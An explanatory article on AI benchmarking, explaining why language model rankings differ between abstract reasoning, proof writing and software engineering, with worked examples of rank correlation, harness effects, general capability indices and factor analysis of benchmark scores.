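# Why language model rankings differ between abstract reasoning, proof writing and software engineering

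## Benchmarks, rankings and what it means for a ranking to carry over

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers and buyers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model attempts the same tasks, the rule marks each attempt, and the average mark is the model's score. Sorting the models by score gives a ranking, or leaderboard. People also rely on the ranking for work outside the benchmark, and often assume that the top model on a reasoning test will also be the best at writing proofs or working on code.

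A leaderboard is built from a table with a row for each model, a column for each task and a mark in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats this table as the basic object of evaluation and catalogues 84 benchmarks that fit it. Most marks are pass or fail, though some tasks allow partial credit. Averaging a row hides which tasks the model solved, so two models that both score 60% may have solved quite different tasks. Ranking the models by their averages also hides how far apart they were.

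The larger leap is in interpreting the score. A companion chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions correctly. Saying that the model "reasons well" is a claim about tasks with different wording, formats and conditions, and testing it on more questions of the same kind would not support that claim. The chapter also imagines a coding benchmark whose questions came from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change when evaluators run it twice, but the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the scores measure memory.

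### The task families

A task family is a group of tasks that call for the same kind of work.

Leaderboards use "abstract reasoning" for two different kinds of test, one of which is the grid puzzle. In the smallest example in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, each demonstration shows a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, paired with a grid in which all four cells have that colour. The solver gets a new grid with one coloured cell and has to fill it in the same way. Real puzzles are much harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in as many as ten colours, typically with two to five demonstrations of an unstated rule. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

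The other kind is the expert question set. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which energy difference would let an observer tell them apart. A short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, here by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is big enough. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, which is broader and more obscure, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from subject experts and rejected any that leading models of the time could already answer. One of them, reprinted in *Superminds Test* (2026), asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports (six). Answering that question takes a great deal of knowledge, while solving the grid puzzle takes almost none, so "abstract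 reasoning" is a loose label for the two kinds of benchmark.

One small fact can illustrate the next four families: the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

A final-answer mathematics benchmark might ask "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?", and a program would compare the reply with 10,000. A model that noticed that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and guessed that the pattern continues, would get full marks.

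A written proof is a mathematical proof in ordinary language, which people or other models grade. A task might be "Prove that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*²". A model gets little or no credit for just guessing the pattern. It has to give a reason, for instance that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)², so the pattern always continues.

A formal proof is a proof in a language such as Lean, which a program checks step by step. The model receives the statement as code and must supply a proof that the checker accepts:

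```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

Scoring a proof written in Lean doesn't depend on a grader's judgement, but the model needs to know Lean's syntax and the names of facts in its library, which have little to do with seeing why a statement is true.

In single-program coding, the model writes one short program. A task might be "Write a function that takes a whole number and returns true if it is the sum of the first *n* odd numbers for some *n*." The evaluator runs the function on inputs that the model has not seen. These sums are the perfect squares, so a sensible tester would include a very large square, on which a solution that relies on rounded square roots fails.

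A repository-level task asks a system to change a full existing codebase, and the evaluator checks the result by running tests. Each task in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) has a written instruction, a copy of the codebase as it stood before the developers made the change, and a hidden set of tests. Some tests fail at the start and must pass afterwards. Others pass at the start and must still pass, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. One task, from the vulnerability scanner *vuls*, involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the program should use the name of its folder, without the ending ".app". The original instruction didn't mention removing the ending, and no system passed. After engineers added this, all five systems they tried passed.

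### Saturation, and one number for each model

GPQA Diamond is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. On the leaderboard of the evaluation company Vals AI, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the first model has 95.45% and the tenth 93.18%, a gap of between four and five questions, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, an open implementation of the same test, gives a standard error of 1.8 points for a score of 92.9%, so chance alone could reorder most of the top ten.

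A benchmark can also be saturated on most of its tasks and still informative on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on 591 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. On the other 51, which Dan and colleagues set apart as a hard split, Astra solves 46 and Gemini solves 30.

Evaluators often boil many benchmarks down to a general factor, a single estimated quantity per model that accounts for much of its scores on many benchmarks at once. The research group Epoch AI publishes one. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* is

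$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with capability 150 should therefore get about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Far above or below the difficulty the curve goes flat, which is saturation in mathematical form.

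A model's residual on a benchmark is the difference between its score and the score the general factor predicts. If the model with capability 150 got 65% on WeirdML instead of the predicted 59%, its residual there would be plus 6 points. A model with a special talent for proofs or software would have positive residuals on those benchmarks. Even a general factor that fits well is only a summary of the scores, because, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, the same scores can arise from one ability that affects every benchmark or from several abilities that tend to rise together.

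### When two rankings agree

Rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely two orderings of the same models agree. The usual version is Spearman's rho. For each of *n* models, take the difference *d* between its place in one ranking and its place in the other, square it, and add up the squares. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose five models rank A B C D E on one benchmark and B A D C E on another. Four models have moved by one place and E has not moved, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8. Most people would call that strong agreement, even though the top model has changed from A to B.

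Two rankings can also have the same winner but no rank correlation. If one benchmark ranks five models A B C D E and another ranks them A E D C B, the squared differences in rank are 0, 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, and ρ is exactly 0. Someone buying one model usually wants to know which is best, and ρ doesn't show that, so a report of a high or low correlation should also give the top of both rankings.

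People often confuse three claims about task families: that scores differ between them, that the order of the models differs, and that the best model differs. Only the last two matter for choosing a model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each run in its maker's own coding software, solve 99.4% and 96.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran both setups on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs, and Claude solved 49.2% and Astra 55.6%. Both scores are more than 40 points lower, which shows that Terminal-Bench 4 is harder but gives a buyer no reason to prefer either model.

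The two models also change places, which would matter to a buyer, but the evidence for the change is not very solid. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench 4 by four tasks out of 63, and Li and colleagues ran Claude at a lower reasoning setting than Dan and colleagues did. With only two models, a change in the order is also a change of winner. In a longer list, the order can change while the winner stays the same. Whether that matters depends on the buyer. Someone who has ruled out the top model on price cares about the order further down.

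### Why an agent's score belongs to a model and a harness together

Even in a quiz, where the model replies once and a program marks the reply, the ranking can depend on the settings. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) varied the answer format and the scoring rule over 26 configurations of a test with 3,679 questions, and four different models each came first in at least one configuration.

A language model only produces text, so software engineering tasks also need a program that opens files, runs commands and shows the model the results. This program is called a harness, though many authors call it a scaffold. It gives the model tools, a turn limit and a way to submit its work, and it determines what the model can still see when the conversation grows too long. A model that works through a harness over many steps is called an agent.

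Small design choices in a harness can cause a model to fail tasks. Li and colleagues found that the PI harness sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most of its commands under PI. The OpenHands harness stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, kept sending an edit command with a required part missing.

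Their scores show how much this can change a ranking. The table gives each model's score as a percentage, with its rank in brackets. TUA-Bench is a set of general terminal tasks.

| Model | TUA-Bench, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 4, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 4, PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2 (1) | 57.1 (1) | 30.2 (3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.0 (3) | 49.2 (2) | 60.3 (1) |
| GLM-5.3 | 62.9 (2) | 41.3 (3) | 31.7 (2) |
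| Kimi K3 | 50.5 (5) | 11.1 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.5 (4) | 3.2 (5) | 6.3 (5) |

When the harness is OpenHands in both cases and only the tasks change, the rank correlation ρ between the two rankings is 0.8 and the same model leads. When the Terminal-Bench tasks stay the same and the harness changes, ρ is 0.7 and a different model leads. With five models, ρ can only change in steps of 0.1, so the two correlations hardly differ. The change of leader is harder to dismiss, because Claude drops from 36 solved tasks to 19 while Astra rises from 31 to 38.

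Researchers disagree about how typical this is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that among models of similar strength, on long tasks, the harness often matters as much as the model or more. They cite Claude Opus 4.5, an older model that scored 45.9% on the original SWE-Bench Pro under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own, while the six leading models under the standard harness spanned only 4.9 points. Dan and colleagues ran three models under three harnesses on their revised version and found a much smaller effect for the two stronger models. The best and worst harnesses were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for the weaker model, Inkling. Both stronger models solve about 96% of those tasks or more, so the harness has little effect on their scores, and this result is probably weaker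 evidence about harder work. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found gaps of 0 to 8 points in pass rate, most of them within the range of chance, but the amount of text a model processed per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

Some of the apparent harness effect is noise. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that on SWE-bench, an older leaderboard, a single model's scores typically ranged over 15.6 points under different harnesses. But repeat submissions of the same model with the same harness, at different dates, ranged over 5.4 points.

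*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable the rankings are on 22 agent benchmarks, using a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every difference would persist under fresh conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models across harnesses. Adding more tasks barely improved the reliability of the model rankings, because too few harnesses had been tested. An agent leaderboard is therefore decent evidence about the model-harness pairs on it and much weaker evidence about the models.

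The same issue arises in abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the grid benchmark, replaces static puzzles with interactive environments, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results under two official harnesses. One custom system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reached 100% on the public demonstration games.

### The question

Whether a lead on one task family predicts a lead on another depends on which models are compared. A lead here means a margin larger than chance would produce, measured under a stated harness if the task needs one. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a list that mixes old and new models will show high correlations between tasks. The correlation falls when all the models are of similar strength (range restriction). For a buyer, the relevant test is predictive validity, meaning how well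 scores on one set of tasks predict scores on tasks not yet tried. Predictions may also be more accurate between some task families than others. For example, a lead in final-answer mathematics could predict a lead in written proofs well but a lead in repository-level work poorly.

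## How much of the score table one general factor explains

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them, and this is the strongest evidence that a lead carries over from one task family to another. Epoch AI calculated Spearman's ρ for each pair of benchmarks in a subset of its database where every pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.73. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.73 means that two models picked at random come out in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks.

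Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median ρ was 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories, which means about 80% and 75% of model pairs, respectively, were in the same order. These medians come from the summary of Epoch AI's write-up, and the methods text swaps them. The summary is almost certainly right, because it describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within them. The summary also gives 17 benchmarks where the methods text gives 15. Either count could be right, and it makes little difference.

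In these data, a model that beats another on one maths benchmark is nearly as likely to beat it on a coding benchmark as on a second maths benchmark.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar results in their own test runs. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* covers 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of them about capabilities and the rest about safety. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or comprehension. If the labels are informative, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Among the capability benchmarks, sharing a label often didn't make the rankings more alike, and summarisation was the only concept that was distinct from the others.

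Desai and colleagues then repeated the comparison question by question. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict which ones each model got right, using either a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

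Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact match, or free text graded by a language model) predicted a higher correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. Benchmarks graded by a language model mostly formed a group of their own. Some of them test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the effect of format may be smaller among capability tests alone. Still, models often grade written proofs, so part of any gap between proof and final-answer scores could come from the grading. The study does not cover agents, because Desai and colleagues left out every task that takes more than one turn.

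### The index as a prediction

Epoch AI's general factor, the Epoch Capabilities Index, now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them.

In the index's formula, a model's expected score depends on its capability *C* and on the benchmark's difficulty *D* and slope α, and it rises with *C* on every benchmark. If the formula held exactly, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, apart from ties near 0% and 100%. All real disagreement between rankings must therefore appear in the residuals, so the formula's fit directly measures how far a ranking on one benchmark holds on others.

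The formula can also turn a score on one benchmark into a prediction for another. Solving it for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

where *s* is the model's score on benchmark *b*. Take WeirdML and ARC-AGI again, with their shared difficulty of 145.4 and slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, and suppose that a new model gets 70% on WeirdML and nobody has run it on ARC-AGI. The logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85, and dividing by 0.08 gives 10.6, so the model's capability is about 156. Multiplying 10.6 by 0.21 gives 2.22, and 1/(1 + e^(-2.22)) is 0.90, so the model should get about 90% on ARC-AGI. If it had scored 65% on WeirdML, the prediction would have been 84%. One score is a shaky basis for a prediction, which is why Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an index value.

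Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this formula on a table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The table had 1,324 scores, so about four fifths of its cells were empty. The formula explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also compared the index with time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. A line fitted to about 60% of the models explained 85% of the variation in (log) time horizon among the others. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median single benchmark explained 62%. A few single benchmarks explained more than the index, but each of those had data for at most 13 models.

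These fits are good for a formula with one number per model, but the models range from very weak to very strong, which makes any fit look better. Models with the same index value can also score very differently on a particular benchmark. In Epoch AI's table of index values and scores, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini, both at their high reasoning settings, have almost the same index, 144.3 and 144.1. They score 84% and 87% on a mock version of a US mathematics competition, but 10% and 20% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

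Ho and colleagues used a single number for capability because it was the simplest version and they wanted to see whether it would be informative. They don't claim that capability is one number, and they expect a single number to describe models poorly when developers optimise for different things. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore refits the index to maths or software benchmarks alone.

### What principal component analysis finds

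Unlike the index, principal component analysis doesn't assume a single factor in advance. With two benchmarks, each model can be plotted as a point on a chart with one benchmark on each axis. If the benchmarks rank the models similarly, the points form a long thin cloud from bottom left to top right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining spread. With dozens of benchmarks the chart has dozens of axes, but the procedure is the same. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, and the shares add up to 100%.

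Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and fairly similar. GPQA Diamond has a weight of 0.30, the code-editing benchmark Aider polyglot 0.29, the mock mathematics competition 0.28, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software repositories) 0.23, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath 0.19. If the main difference between models were a trade-off between maths and software skill, the maths and software weights would have opposite signs.

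Whether "about half" is a lot depends on how many benchmarks there are. If *K* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of benchmarks correlates at *r* = 0.5, one general factor explains 75% of the variance for two benchmarks, 60% for five and 52% for thirty. So when one factor explains half the variance in a wide table, the average correlation is around 0.5. That is weaker than the median of 0.73 in Epoch AI's correlation study, probably because the wider table includes benchmarks that few models have taken.

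Epoch AI also compared the later components with what a table of random numbers of the same shape would give. Only the second, which mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's, was near the borderline, and the others were no larger than noise. The analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the table look somewhat more one-dimensional than it is.

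A large first component has at least two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers fund work on each one. If the deep explanation is right, the leading model should also do well on a task that no developer has worked on, whereas the contingent explanation gives little reason to expect that. Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

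### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

Psychologists have argued about a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Factor analysis, which grew out of that work, tries to explain a table of scores with a few unobserved abilities, or factors. Unlike principal component analysis, it models only the variance that tasks share and sets aside the variance specific to one task.

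Researchers who applied these methods to language models have reported between one and eight factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found statistical support for only one. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports two, safety and general reasoning. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Kearns (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, settled on five. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, extracted eight.

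| Study | Models | Tasks | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of a structure set in advance | 1 dominant |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
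| Ai2 | 100 | 16 | Same two dimensions in repeated fits | 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when to stop extracting factors. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than one average benchmark, which means a size (eigenvalue) above 1. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data of the same shape. In one of Krakauer's tables, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second factor has a size of 1.49, so Kaiser's rule keeps it. But about one random table in twenty of that shape has a second factor above 1.92, so parallel analysis drops it. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a target of 85% of the variance, which pushes the count up. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

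The number of factors found also depends on the number of models. Kearns and Krakauer both used parallel analysis, but Kearns found five factors and Krakauer found one. Kearns had 4,395 models, and in a random table with that many rows and 19 columns, even the largest factor has an eigenvalue only a little above 1, so fairly small patterns count as factors. In Krakauer's nine-model table, the largest factor needs an eigenvalue above 2.91 to count. Finding one factor in a table that small means that the data can't establish a second, which is much weaker than showing that there isn't one.

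The choice of tasks probably matters most. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor is based on tests of how well a model predicts raw text. Models that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, tended to score lower on this factor (a correlation of -0.50). Leaderboards today rarely include such tests, so the factor would not appear in their scores. Ai2 used ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, and found two dimensions, safety and reasoning. The six reasoning benchmarks, which include science questions, competition maths and instruction following, all correlate with the reasoning dimension at 0.67 to 0.97. Ai2 warns that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac's data came mostly from a single exam-style benchmark, MMLU, so it is not very surprising that they found one factor.

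Some of the factor counts are also compatible with one another. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning and comprehension factors correlate at 0.51, so there could be a general factor above them. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from an open leaderboard with six benchmarks. They preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. That structure can be counted as one factor or seven, depending on whether the benchmark-specific factors are included.

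When choosing a model, what the first factor represents matters more than how many factors follow it. Kearns argues that it is largely a proxy for model size. Across 19 reasoning puzzles, the average ρ between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, and 77% after removing the trend over release dates. So size and date explain some of the agreement between rankings, but much of it remains after either correction.

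Krakauer also argues that this general factor is weakening as developers specialise, and that it hides trade-offs between skills. The evidence for both claims is thin. The first component's share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months, but a couple of unusual models could produce that drop. After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of -0.24. But the component weights all five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others, so the leftovers will correlate at about -1/(5 - 1) = -0.25 on average even if no skill comes at another's expense. The pairs that stay positive are more interesting. Competition maths still correlates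 with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and school arithmetic with short programs at 0.53, which hints at two groups of benchmarks, though the data cover only 19 models.

These factor counts include very little proof writing or repository-level work. Kearns's 19 tasks and Ai2's 16 benchmarks include neither. Krakauer collected scores on SWE-bench Verified, but only about a fifth of the models had one, so Krakauer left it out of the main analysis. Epoch AI's component includes repository repairs and very hard maths, so it is the most relevant result here, although its method is the crudest.

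### Why the correlation falls among close rivals

All these correlations depend on which models are in the table. A simple model makes the effect of range restriction exact. Suppose that a model's scores on two benchmarks are

$$X = G + S_1, \qquad Y = G + S_2$$

where *G* is a general part that both benchmarks share, and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are specific parts that are independent of *G* and of each other, with the same variance. The only thing that *X* and *Y* have in common is *G*, so their covariance is var(*G*). Each score has variance var(*G*) + var(*S*). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

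$$r = \frac{\operatorname{var}(G)}{\operatorname{var}(G) + \operatorname{var}(S)}$$

If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a table and specific ability on each benchmark has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between two benchmarks is 100/(100 + 9) = 0.92. Among competing models from one season, the standard deviation of general ability might be only 2 points. Their specific abilities vary as much as before, so the correlation between the same two benchmarks falls to 4/(4 + 9) = 0.31. If both kinds of ability are normally distributed, a model that beats another on the first benchmark also beats it on the second 87% of the time in the full table, but 60% of the time among the competing models.

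By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 means that the specific variance is 0.37 times the general variance. If the specific standard deviation stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.40 when the general standard deviation halves, and to 0.14 when it falls to a quarter.

Real tables do have this problem. Epoch AI's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another benchmark in the study, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models since December 2024, so its scores can more easily diverge from those on the others. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 2.0 had a capability of 1.40 and GPT-5 had 2.65, but the ten best models were all within about 0.2 of one another. The frontier was rising by 0.55 a year, so 0.2 is four to five months of progress.

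Models from the same period can still differ widely in general ability, so restricting a table to one period doesn't remove the effect of that spread on the general factor. Krakauer treats the strong first component among models from a single period as the best evidence that the general factor isn't just a product of time. But GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat came out four months apart in 2023, and they score 58 and 0 on Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale of general ability. Desai and colleagues found that their results held separately for models from before and after October 2024, but their open models range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Neither test provides much evidence about the general factor among three or four models of nearly equal strength.

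The simple model could be too pessimistic about rivals. Developers copy one another's methods, and if this makes their specific strengths more alike, var(*S*) shrinks along with var(*G*) and the correlation holds up better. It is also unrealistic to treat all specific strengths as independent, because two maths benchmarks surely share some of theirs. Suppose that half of the specific variance is common to benchmarks of the same family:

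| Spread of general ability | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

Knowing the family adds almost nothing in the full table, but it makes a large difference among rival models. Epoch AI's narrow gap between 0.79 and 0.68 therefore doesn't rule out a wide gap among the models a buyer is comparing.

### The top of the table

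A table can keep its overall order while its top changes. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues re-ranked the open leaderboard's models by the general factor, after adjusting for things like model size, who submitted a model and how that person had tuned it. The new order agreed well with the published one (ρ = 0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

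This probably overstates how unstable a ranking of leading commercial models would be. Many entries on that leaderboard are small variations on the same few open models, so scores at the top are unusually close, and the adjustments also change the order. But the same mechanism applies to commercial models. Models with high average scores get them partly because they are good and partly because the benchmarks suited them, and a different set will suit different models.

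When scores correlate highly across a wide table, a buyer can reasonably rule out models that are far behind without testing them on the task. Models with index values of 140 and 150 have expected ARC-AGI scores of 25% and 72%, and the weaker model would need an enormous advantage specific to ARC-AGI to close that gap. When models are only a point or two apart, the index gives almost no information about which is better at proofs or software, so a buyer needs results from the relevant task family.

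## Which models are better at mathematics than at software, and by how much

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is relatively better at mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models are relatively better at software. Astra's scores in the two fields differ by six points on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so six points is about five months of progress.

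Gaps like this are in the residuals, the part of the scores that the general factor does not predict. They are small compared with the differences between strong and weak models, and some are probably noise.

### A component that separates Claude from GPT

Epoch AI's principal component analysis found a second component, much smaller than the general one. Seven benchmarks carry about 80% of its weight.

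| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths problems | -0.26 |
| VPCT | Simple physics in pictures | -0.28 |
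| VideoMME | Questions about videos | -0.35 |

Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness". A model scores high on it if, relative to its overall strength, it does well on agent tasks and badly on vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, released between June 2024 and May 2025. The five lowest are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

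The weights give little support for reading this component as a trade-off between maths and software. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square is that benchmark's share of the component. The four agent benchmarks have a combined share of 54%, the two vision benchmarks have 20%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has 7%. None of the seven tests repairing software repositories. GPT-4o mini, a small model with a general index of 127, is near the bottom, probably because it is bad at operating a computer and surely not because it can solve research-level maths problems.

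The component could also be partly an artefact, since its statistical significance is borderline and filling gaps in the table with the scores of similar models may have inflated it. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models, so one real score could count several times.

### How an index for one field works

Epoch AI measures maths and software more directly by refitting its index to one field at a time. The general fit has already estimated a difficulty *D* and a slope α for every benchmark. Epoch AI keeps those values fixed, drops every score from outside the field, and finds the capability *C* that brings the model's predicted scores closest to its real ones:

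$$\min_{C_m}\ \sum_{b\,\in\,\text{field}} \left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}} - s_{m,b}\right)^2$$

Here *s* is the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*. The full version adds a small penalty on large values, which makes the fitting more efficient.

Suppose a model with a general index of 155 is tested on two maths benchmarks with difficulties of 150 and 160, both with a slope of 0.1. The formula predicts scores of 62% and 38%. If the model actually gets 73% and 50%, a capability of 160 fits these scores, so its maths index is 160. It does as well on maths as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other things.

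The five-point gap understates how much better this model is at maths than at other tasks, because its general index includes its maths scores. If the index were a weighted average with a quarter of the weight on maths, the model's level on everything else would be about 153.3, nearly seven points below its maths.

"Typical" here means typical of language models, since the difficulties reflect how other models score, not what people find hard. A model that solves 40% of a set of maths problems and 80% of a set of software tasks can still have the higher index in maths, if the maths problems are much harder for most models.

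Epoch AI also calculates a 90% interval for each domain index. It takes about 1,000 plausible sets of difficulties and slopes from the general fit. For each set, it resamples the model's scores in the field ten times, allowing repeats, and re-estimates the model's capability each time. The interval covers the middle 90% of the resulting estimates.

This works poorly when a model has only two benchmarks in a field. Half the resamples then contain both benchmarks, and the other half contain one of them twice. If the two benchmarks imply capabilities of 164 and 172, the interval will be at least about 8 points wide. If both happen to imply 168, the interval will be narrow, even though a third benchmark might have implied 160.

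### The gaps for current models

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) covers the Claude models with at least two benchmarks in each of software engineering and maths. In most generations, Claude scored above its general index on software and below it on maths. The maths gap has shrunk, and was at most one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Those two models' general indexes are each uncertain by 1.5 to 2 points either way, so their maths gap could easily be zero.

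A pattern that persists over several generations of Claude models is stronger evidence than any single gap, but weaker than several independent confirmations because those models are tested on many of the same benchmarks. If one popular software benchmark happens to suit Claude, it raises the scores of every generation tested on it.

Later models show the same software advantage for Claude. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, with a record 170 for maths and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall, two points below Astra, but 167 for software, three points above it.

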